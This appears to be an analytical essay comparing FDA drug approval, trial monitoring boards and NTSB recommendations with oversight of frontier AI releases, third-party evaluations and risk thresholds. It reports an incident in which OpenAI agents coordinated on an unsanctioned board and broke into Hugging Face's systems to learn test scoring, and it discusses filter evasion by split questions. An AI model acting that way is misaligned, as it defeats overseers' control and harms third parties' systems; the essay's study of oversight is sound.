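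The FDA also decides when to ask for advice, and it has been asking less often. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, suggests that, to protect its reputation, the FDA avoids going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal. This is plausible, but we can't infer a motive from the number of meetings, and the FDA may also hold fewer because they take a lot of time and money.

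Advice is also worth less if the advisers have a stake in the answer. In July 2026, an FDA panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial, as Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. The four were among a group of unapproved peptides popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, had reported before the meeting that some panel members promoted them. FDA staff had also raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. An AI regulator that picked its own advisers and wrote their questions could get the same kind of support for a release its political superiors wanted.

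### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known recent decision against its advisers concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug clears amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identical trials to test whether it also slowed patients' mental decline. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an independent committee had found that they were unlikely to succeed. More results came in after that decision, and in the final data one trial had succeeded and the other had failed.

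The FDA helped Biogen to work out why. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two over a year. The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, and FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-drafted paragraph into the company's section. An internal FDA review found nothing inappropriate about the contacts before Biogen applied for approval, but concluded that the joint document was a mistake because the FDA's offices disagreed about the drug.

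In November 2020, the FDA asked the advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 members voted no, and the other was uncertain. The following April, an internal FDA council also gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval.

Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval instead. This route, for serious illnesses, lets the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. For example, the FDA may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit.

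The FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease on 7 June 2021. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran its drug centre, explained the decision that day in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. She wrote that the drug had clearly reduced plaques in every study that measured them, and that this was "reasonably likely" to slow patients' decline. She also stressed the urgent need for treatments, since more than six million Americans had the disease. The FDA's statistical reviewer had objected that there was no compelling link between clearing plaques and helping patients. The law does not define "reasonably likely", so officials had wide latitude to disagree with the reviewer. The advisory committee never voted on whether reducing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients, because the FDA had not asked it to.

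Three members of the committee resigned, and one called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA had approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages. The agency narrowed the label a month later. In April 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial.

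The FDA's theory about plaques has since gained support. A related drug, lecanemab, also clears them, and a confirmatory trial verified that it helps patients. This doesn't show that aducanumab worked or that the evidence for it was good enough in 2021, and it doesn't justify changing the question after the advisers had answered it. An AI regulator might plan to judge a model by whether skilled testers can get past its filter, receive a bad result, and then switch to judging it by how often it refuses direct requests. One safeguard would be to require the regulator to consult its advisers again whenever it changes the grounds for approval.

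HHS OIG found similar concerns in three of the 24 accelerated approvals it examined, including aducanumab. It had picked ten of the 24 because people had complained about them, so the rate across all accelerated approvals is probably lower. Another of the three was eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. FDA reviewers thought its effect on the surrogate endpoint was too small to predict a benefit. The head of the drug centre approved it anyway, partly because the company might otherwise have run out of money for research. When a similar drug later came up for review, a reviewer doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier approvals. A lenient decision on one AI model could constrain later decisions in the same way, especially as developers already argue that a new model adds little danger if others like it are on the market.

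The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define when an internal council must advise on an accelerated approval. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The inspector general also recommended that the FDA keep proper records of its meetings with companies, and closed that recommendation as implemented.

### Two ways to be wrong

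An approver can make two mistakes: letting a harmful product through or holding back a useful one. Officials usually have more to fear from letting a harmful product through, because people hurt by a bad drug can testify before Congress, while people who die waiting for a good one may never know it existed.

This can distort an official's judgement even if the official never thinks about it. In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous model was 19 times worse than restricting a harmless one, so the developer should restrict a model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 5%. An official who expects 99 times as much blame for a disaster as for a needless delay will want to refuse approval if that probability is above 1%.

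The evidence from the FDA fits this theory only partly. In the first year after a vote, the FDA was slower than its advisers to approve new products, but it was also slow to act on products already on sale. Committees considered safety measures, such as a new warning or a withdrawal, at 27 of the meetings that Zhang and colleagues studied, and in 12 of those cases the FDA had not taken the recommended action a year later. An official who feared only harmful products would have taken these safety measures quickly. The FDA seems to have been reluctant to make changes, whether that meant approving a new product or acting against an existing one.

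Pressure to approve can also be strong when the people waiting for a product are easy to see. Patients' needs featured heavily in the reasons for approving aducanumab. When an advisory committee voted 8 to 6 that the evidence for eteplirsen was insufficient, three of the six dissenters were consumer and patient representatives.

Delaying approval of an AI model would hurt developers and their customers, who would know about it and complain. The people who might die in an outbreak can't organise in advance because nobody knows who they are. An AI regulator might therefore be too lenient until the first disaster and too strict after it.

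### Stopping a trial early

Medicine has another check before a company applies for approval. Sponsors of some trials appoint a data monitoring committee, like the one that assessed the aducanumab trials. This independent group recommends whether to continue, change or stop a trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), but the sponsor makes the decision.

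In many trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't influence the results. The data monitoring committee sees unmasked data, so it can tell whether more people are dying in one group than in the other (Advarra's *Understanding FDA’s 2024 Draft Guidance on DMCs*). Under the draft guidance, the committee should keep separate minutes of its closed sessions, and the FDA can request these minutes after the trial (Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*).

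The committee usually works with a stopping rule that the sponsor and its statisticians wrote before the trial. Suppose half the patients get a new heart drug and half get a placebo. The rule might be to stop if at least 14 of the first 20 deaths occur in the drug group. If the drug has no effect on survival, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and the rule would stop the trial by chance 5.8% of the time.

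The committee would rather not wait for 20 deaths, so it might also check the results after ten and stop if at least eight were in the drug group. But checking twice creates two opportunities for a false alarm, which raises the probability of wrongly stopping the trial to 8.9%. Statisticians address this by requiring stronger evidence at the early check. If the committee stops after ten deaths only when at least nine were in the drug group, the probability falls to 6.2%.

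| Stopping rule | Chance of stopping if the drug is harmless | Chance of stopping if the drug doubles the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 deaths in the drug group | 5.8% | 48% |
| 8 of the first 10, or 14 of 20 | 8.9% | 53% |
| 9 of the first 10, or 14 of 20 | 6.2% | 49% |

The last column shows that even if the drug doubled the risk of death, with about two in three deaths in the drug group, each of these careful rules would fail to stop the trial about half the time. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous drugs but also stop more trials of harmless ones. The sponsor should choose the threshold in advance, because anyone who has seen the results can set it just above or below them.

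Trials can also have rules for stopping when success looks unlikely. The aducanumab trials ended for this reason, but the forecast of failure turned out to be wrong for one of them. Stopping early also left the trials incomplete, and experts disputed for years what the results meant.

### A monitoring board for AI

An AI developer could appoint a similar board for training or for a staged release. Stein and colleagues advise developers to commit before an audit to specific actions for each possible result. The board would add independent members to see the results and report publicly, or at least to a regulator, whether the developer had kept those commitments.

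In the biology case, the developer might first offer the model to a few hundred verified laboratories, then to paying customers, and finally to everyone. Before the first stage, it would agree with the board to pause the rollout if testers got past the filter in less than a week, or if monitoring found an account that had collected most of the steps for growing a dangerous microbe. During training, the board could review test results each time the computing power used doubled, under a rule stating which results would pause training until better safeguards were ready.

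The comparison with medicine is weakest on counting harms. A drug trial has a placebo group, which shows how many deaths to expect without the drug, but an AI release usually has no such group. Attackers might also wait for the public release, so a first stage without attacks would prove little. Because a single successful attack could be catastrophic, the rule would have to be triggered by warning signs such as a broken filter.

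Repeated testing could also work in the developer's favour. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer runs the test five times and the results are independent, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the developer report all of them.

A drug company that ignores its monitoring committee still has to submit its results to the FDA. Without a law on AI releases, a developer that ignored its board might not have to answer to anyone. At a minimum, the developer should have to give the board a written explanation of its decision, which a regulator should be able to read.

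### Reopening a decision

The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, but this can take years if the company resists. In 2011, it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit in 2019, and in October 2020 the FDA announced that it intended to withdraw approval. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, and patients could buy the drug until then.

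Companies often fail to do promised research once they have permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require companies to start confirmatory trials before approval, and lets it withdraw accelerated approvals faster.

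These delays helped the companies, which could keep selling while the question was open. An AI regulator could reverse the incentive by approving models for a fixed period and letting approval lapse unless the developer supplied the promised evidence. New models come out every few months, so a hearing two years later would be useless. Large customers can sometimes act faster than a regulator, as Medicare did with aducanumab, and a government that buys AI services could apply similar pressure.

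Any authority also needs enough staff to keep reviewing old decisions while it makes new ones. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In December it again had an acting commissioner (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The case for giving a decision to a regulator therefore depends on what the regulator will be like in ten years, as well as what it is like now.

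### Why AI would be harder to approve

The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Because AI models keep changing, a regulator might learn little about one version from an incident with another, and it would have to decide which changes require a new application.

AI safety evaluations also have no agreed endpoint. A cancer trial can measure how long patients live, but most tests of dangerous abilities measure something closer to a surrogate. In the biology case, the developer measured the quality of written plans because it could not ethically measure outbreaks. The FDA could demand a trial of whether clearing plaques helped patients. An AI regulator could ask for a better surrogate, such as a study of hands-on work with a harmless microbe, but could never order a trial with real attackers and a real pathogen.

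Patients generally want a drug to work safely, whereas attackers look for ways to make a model do harm. Testers can try to think like attackers, but they mostly check for dangers somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Refusing to approve an AI model also protects the public less than refusing to approve a drug. A rejected drug usually goes unused, but someone could still steal a rejected model's weights. A regulator that can block a release therefore also needs power over how the developer stores the model.

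## Do developers act on findings they are free to ignore?

Most AI developers don't have to act on an outside assessor's findings. They can fix the problem, dispute the finding or say nothing. If they usually fixed the problem, there would be less reason to give anyone else power over their releases, but better evaluations would make little difference on their own if developers usually did nothing.

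### The Belfer study

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

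Many findings don't call for a response, so the researchers kept only the 211 that were adverse, came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, which were set in advance. The frameworks were a good standard to use because a company can't easily object that it never regarded such things as dangerous.

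The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. They counted only concrete mitigations, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly described and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%).

This is a strict test. Suppose that, in the biology case, a university team reports that people can get past the filter by splitting up their questions. The developer could react in several ways:

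| What the developer does | Does it count as a response? |
|---|---|
| Adds account monitoring and credits the team's report | Yes |
| Adds account monitoring and tells nobody | No |
| Announces better biology safeguards without mentioning the report | No |
| Explains convincingly why the finding is wrong | No, since an explanation isn't a mitigation |
| Does nothing | No |

Only the last of these is clearly irresponsible. The 86% is the share of significant findings without a public record of a fix, and the share that developers ignored could be much lower. A developer can have good reason to keep quiet about a fix, since announcing it might help attackers find similar weaknesses, but it may also just want to avoid admitting that it released a flawed product.

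The sample may also leave out flaws that developers fixed before release, because an assessor who reported such a flaw privately may never publish it. The newest findings were only about three months old when the study came out, so developers had had little time to respond to them. However, the study counts any mitigation a company documented, whether or not it worked, so some of the 25 documented responses may have achieved little.

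Even so, the result is bad for developers who want the public to trust their judgement. In 154 cases, a customer or official relying on public information could not tell whether a significant hazard remained. A developer that had fixed most of these problems could have shown this fairly easily.

Governments did little better. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

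Some findings may have gone unanswered because they never reached anyone who could act on them. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI models and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel covered their finding. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers need to know which version of a model had the flaw and how the person reporting it got access to the model, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Organisations that receive reports rarely pass them on, so a researcher whose technique works on five companies' models may have to file five different reports.

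Longpre and colleagues built a tool that produces one standard report and can send it to several recipients. This should remove a common excuse for silence, but a developer can still ignore a clear report.

### Findings that led to changes

Developers do act on some findings. According to the think tank CEPA, Britain's AI Security Institute found over a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that people could have exploited to make biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. The institute had no power to require the fixes. CEPA doesn't say who checked them, but if its account is right, advice alone prevented a serious danger.

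Anthropic also acted quickly during METR's three-week assessment of the company's internal monitoring in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that it fixed one gap less than 24 hours after METR identified it. An assessor who had to issue a formal order and wait for an appeal could hardly have got a faster fix. But METR's public report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused, and the two organisations had only tentatively planned a follow-up.

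In both cases, the developer cooperated with the assessors, who found specific technical flaws that its engineers could fix. It is much harder to act on a finding that the company's whole assessment of a risk is wrong, because the remedy may be to slow down or accept stricter rules.

METR's dispute with Anthropic about automated AI research was of this kind. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, so most readers could not have judged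 the dispute for themselves.

METR later got access to more of Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

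Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so the announcement does not show that Anthropic accepted METR's finding about the present.

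The announcement also appeared in an amended securities filing, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. American law penalises companies that mislead investors in such filings. Anthropic's lawyers may therefore have influenced the timing as much as METR did, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered.

Meeting the threshold can trigger the outside review that Anthropic's policy requires for some Risk Reports, but it isn't a mitigation in itself. The announcement would probably not count as a response under the Belfer study's rules.

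### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

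OpenAI was generous in some ways. The investigators planned to spend two days on site, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete records. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators couldn't read all this in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

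OpenAI also chose the dates that the inquiry would cover, and earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, except a basic description of the engagement. METR stated that, apart from redactions METR had marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

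The most important restriction here was that the investigators did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI wrote its own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but not of how OpenAI planned to respond.

METR had published a more ambitious plan for such inquiries the day before its first visit. The Decoder reports that, under the plan, investigators would trace the behaviour to its causes and assess whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address them. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggested a narrower inquiry could first establish the basic facts. The Hugging Face inquiry did roughly that, but OpenAI has no obligation to allow the longer investigation.

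METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for it. The investigators knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they wrote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no evidence that it softened a substantive one. But an assessor that has to worry about being invited back is in a poor position to demand that a company respond to its findings.

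### A duty to respond

A legislature could leave the choice of mitigations to developers, rather than assessors or officials, and still require developers to respond to serious findings. Under this duty, a developer would have to state in writing, by a fixed date, whether it accepted the finding and what it would do. It would also have to say when any planned fix would be ready, or explain why it refused to make one.

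This suits the division between risk assessment and risk management. An assessor can be right that a filter is weak, but the developer can still have a good reason to reject the assessor's preferred fix, such as that it would lock out hospital laboratories. The developer needn't give that reason if the assessor's recommendation is only advice, and may not get the chance to if it is a command.

American transport has worked this way for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads and water. It determines the probable cause and recommends that regulators, companies and others make changes, but it cannot order them to do so. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, it recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) re-examine the assumptions manufacturers made about how pilots would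 react, but only the FAA could change the rules.

Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA and the railway regulator, to reply in writing within 90 days to any board recommendation addressed to the Secretary. The reply must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for anything it adopts and reasons for anything it refuses. The board publishes the recommendations and replies, and rates each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. A recommendation stays open until the board decides that the recipient has done enough or that further waiting is pointless.

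By the board's own count, recipients have acted acceptably on more than 80% of its recommendations. That is much higher than the 14% of significant AI findings that had a documented response, but the two figures measure different things. The board may wait years before it closes a recommendation, and it judges the results itself. It may also avoid recommending things that nobody would do. Many of its recommendations go to regulators, which can then compel a whole industry to change. The legal deadline for responding binds the Secretary of Transportation but not private companies, although the board asks them to reply too. The NTSB's record is good evidence that an investigator can have a lot of influence without the power to give orders, but weaker evidence that a duty to respond would work on AI developers if no regulator backed it.

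The board's investigators also have powers that METR lacked at OpenAI. They decide what to investigate and can compel people to hand over evidence. A manufacturer's engineers may help establish the facts, but they don't take part in the analysis or decide what the board publishes. If a developer could choose which questions an investigator asked, it could avoid many of the findings it would otherwise have to respond to.

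### Fifty years without a fix

The NTSB's worst disappointment concerned automatic train controls. In 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year, the board recommended that the railway regulator look into requiring controls that would automatically stop a train if its driver made a mistake. The modern version, positive train control, uses signals and satellite positioning to slow a train that is speeding or about to enter track already in use.

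Railways considered the system too expensive, and their regulator estimated that it would cost far more than the accidents it would prevent. The board kept repeating its advice and put the system on its public list of most wanted improvements. In 2008, a driver who had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people, and a few weeks later Congress passed a law requiring the system by 2015. Congress then extended the deadline, and the railways finished the work at the end of 2020. Over those fifty years, the board investigated more than 150 accidents that the system could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died.

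The regulator's refusal may have been reasonable. Money spent on train control could not be spent on other safety measures, and weighing such costs was the regulator's job, not the board's. The public record made the disagreement visible and gave Congress a well-developed remedy to adopt, but Congress acted only after a disaster. If an AI model could cause much more harm than a train crash, a public record that leads to action only after the harm is not enough. Someone would also need an emergency power to restrict the model.

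### Adapting the duty to AI

A 90-day deadline would be too long for AI, because a developer that releases a model every two months could replace the assessed model before its reply was due. A workable rule might give the developer a few days to reply to a finding that could contribute to a catastrophe and a few weeks for other serious findings. If an assessor reports a finding during pre-release testing, the reply could be due before the release.

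Requiring developers to answer findings needn't burden them heavily. The 179 significant findings in the Belfer study span 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. The number would probably grow if developers had to answer every finding, especially now that AI can help people produce plausible reports easily. The requirement could therefore cover only findings from government institutes and licensed assessors, plus any others that a public body decides deserve a reply.

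Developers would also worry that what they put in writing could be used in court. Charnock and colleagues point to a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that expects its reply to appear in court may let its lawyers write it, and they may disclose very little. American law partly addresses this problem in transport by barring the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would encourage frank replies, but it could make it harder for victims to prove what a developer knew. A narrower rule could protect only the reply and leave the underlying records available to courts.

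Someone also has to check that the promised fix works. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company document and justify what it has done, and that the assessor then retest the system. Without the retest, a company could meet a duty to respond with written assurances alone.

A developer may pass a retest by repairing only what the assessor tested, leaving the wider weakness in place. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a commercial version of this problem. Six imaginary AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers react to one another over 40 monthly rounds. The companies see test scores, but not exactly how much each ability counts towards them. They learn from experience which investments raise their scores, and these may not be the investments that customers need.

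In the simulation, keeping the test questions and their weighting private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most of the tests but widened the gap on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction, because they chose many of its features by hand and real companies may behave differently. The hypothesis is still useful for designing retests. In the biology case, an assessor who retried the original split-up questions would learn whether the developer had blocked them. Fresh questions would be better, but only if they still measured how much a beginner could learn about growing a dangerous microbe.

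The simulation also includes a regulator that sees public scores and incidents, but not the companies' true abilities, and responds with increasingly severe measures. A real regulator that relied on publicity would be in much the same position. If developers had a duty to respond to findings, the regulator would have better information and could concentrate on findings that a developer had rejected for weak reasons or had promised to fix but hadn't.

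### Who hears about an unresolved problem

A written reply is of little use if the wrong person writes it. For example, an assessor might report a weak filter to the team that built it, and that team might sincerely believe the filter is good enough. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose an escalation procedure for embedded assessments, in which serious or unresolved problems go to people with progressively more authority.

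1. **A senior employee responsible for safety.** This person receives all the findings and is formally accountable for the developer's response.
2. **The board or another oversight body.** It hears about serious problems, and about problems that the safety officer has not resolved.
3. **A government body.** It hears about particularly serious problems that the company's own procedures have failed to address.

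They recommend that developers adopt the first two steps now and add the third as embedded assessments mature. They worry that companies would be less willing to invite assessors in if those assessors could report them to the government. Casper, who led the Belfer study, also co-wrote this proposal.

In the biology case, an embedded assessor might discover that account monitoring misses people who spread their questions over several accounts. She reports this to the safety officer, who replies that the company will deal with it in the next model. She thinks the danger is too great to wait, so she takes the matter to the board's safety committee. The committee can ask the chief executive why a fix that would take a few weeks should wait months, a question the safety officer may not have felt able to ask. If the committee also decides to wait, the assessor sends the government a largely unredacted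 report.

Each step has weaknesses. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approve releases together, so an assessor who went to the officer would be asking one of the people who made the decision to reconsider it. However, the officer would understand the issue and could act the same day. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but other developers' boards may have less power or independence. Google's framework doesn't name the people who accept a residual risk, so any agreement between Google and the assessor would need to name them.

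The assessor also has to know that the problem is unresolved. An assessor who visits for three weeks may learn only at the next visit, if there is one, that the developer never made the repair it promised. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously. They also want assessors to publish a detailed report at least every three months, including any unaddressed recommendations. The developer would in effect accept a voluntary duty to respond, by publishing its own plan with a timetable, its reasons for rejecting any recommendations, and regular progress updates.

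Some contract terms that developers might ask for would undermine the arrangement. The researchers discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer stop an assessor from publishing findings, though the public would still learn that the assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it after a bad result, when the public would most need a reply.

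The proposal leaves open how serious a problem must be before it moves up a step. If the rules are vague, an assessor who hopes to be invited back may decide that a problem isn't serious enough. The agreement could instead send any significant problem to the board automatically if the safety officer hasn't resolved it within, say, two weeks. The assessor would then not have to accuse anyone of bad faith. For emergencies, a law could require the assessor to go straight to the government, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would when a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

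Individual assessors also need protection, because their employer may prefer to stay on good terms with the developer. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to preserve assessors' right to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from their employer or the developer.

The last step also depends on which government the assessor can turn to. In the EU, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself, and the Commission could request restrictions. In the UK, ministers have no specific power to stop a release. In the United States, CAISI could examine the problem but not order a fix.

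## Who sets the level of acceptable risk, and when

If an assessor tells a developer's board that a filter is weak, the directors will want to know how weak a filter can be before the risk is unacceptable. Someone has to set that threshold, either before the test, by promising a certain response to a certain result, or afterward, by judging each case on its results.

### Deciding before or after the results

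In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, argued for deciding in advance. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain mitigations in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if the mitigations aren't ready.

Karnofsky's main example of an if-then commitment concerns biological and chemical weapons. The commitment applies if a model could give a malicious person without special expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get this help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.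 Because tests are imprecise, the developer can act when a model gets close to the threshold.

The main advantage of deciding in advance is that the company doesn't yet know what it will have to give up. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, once the results arrive, the company has a strong incentive to argue that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A conditional promise can also win support from people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive, since those who expect none for decades expect to give up little by making it. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) add in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that experts will disagree about thresholds, and that it is much better for them to disagree while designing the test than after seeing the score.

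Anthropic has the longest experience with such promises, with mixed results. Karnofsky, who now works at the company, believes its old pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards led to much better defences against jailbreaks, which took help from many departments with other priorities.

But Anthropic also found its preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they couldn't show that the risk was high either. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

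A strict promise to act on a finding can also shift pressure from the decision about what to do to the finding itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay on the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the higher thresholds, because crossing one could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. After the February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which fits Karnofsky's account but doesn't prove it.

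The promised response may also turn out to be poor. Karnofsky worries that the old policy's focus on protecting model weights drew effort away from duller security work that would have stopped more kinds of attack. A promise also can't cover a danger that nobody thought to include, as Anthropic found with the hacking ability of Mythos.

Critics reply that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. However, a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. GovAI first reacted badly to the rewrite, but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about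 its constraints than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

This history is better evidence against promises a company makes to itself than against deciding in advance. Anthropic wrote the promise, judged whether a model had triggered it, and could cancel it. If a regulator had set the threshold and an outside assessor had judged the results, the pressure on Anthropic's staff would have mattered less. The tests would have been just as ambiguous, but a rule can cover inconclusive results, for instance by requiring stronger safeguards until there is better evidence.

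A rule can also leave room for judgement. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing the possible responses beforehand, such as going ahead, strengthening the mitigations, stopping development or withholding the release. The rule could name one of these as the default for each result and let the decision-maker depart from it if they publish their reasons. That would allow for surprises but make it embarrassing to depart from the default just because a launch was near.

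### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. For example, a risk threshold might be that a release must not raise the yearly probability of a deadly outbreak by more than one in 1,000.

Risk thresholds are closer than capability thresholds to what people care about, which is harm such as an outbreak. But testers can measure a model's abilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate risks. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

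With invented figures, the derivation might go like this:

1. **Set the risk threshold.** The release may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an outbreak.
2. **Model the route to harm.** Suppose 20 people a year would try to cause an outbreak with the model's help, and one in ten of them could get the materials. That makes two serious attempts a year.
3. **Find the ability that would break the limit.** With two attempts a year, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of skill at which the model would help more than that.

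If 200 people tried instead of 20, the limit for each attempt would fall to 0.005 points. If a filter reliably stopped nine in ten of the original attempts, the limit would rise to 0.5 points. The same risk threshold can therefore lead to very different capability thresholds, depending on the attackers and the safeguards.

The example also shows why developers don't test for the risk directly. If each volunteer had a 0.05% chance of success, a study would need about 6,000 volunteers to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Developers therefore have to use an easier task and ask experts how performance on it relates to performance on the real task. Gekker and colleagues want the resulting threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, to correspond closely to the danger, and to be clear enough that experts who saw the same results would agree on whether the model had crossed it.

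Developers rarely publish how much risk they will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored one company's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance because it referred to "severe harm" and an "acceptable" level of risk without defining either. They want companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. Without this, outsiders can't tell whether a company's biology threshold is stricter than its hacking threshold, or whether either is strict enough.

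### Who should choose the number

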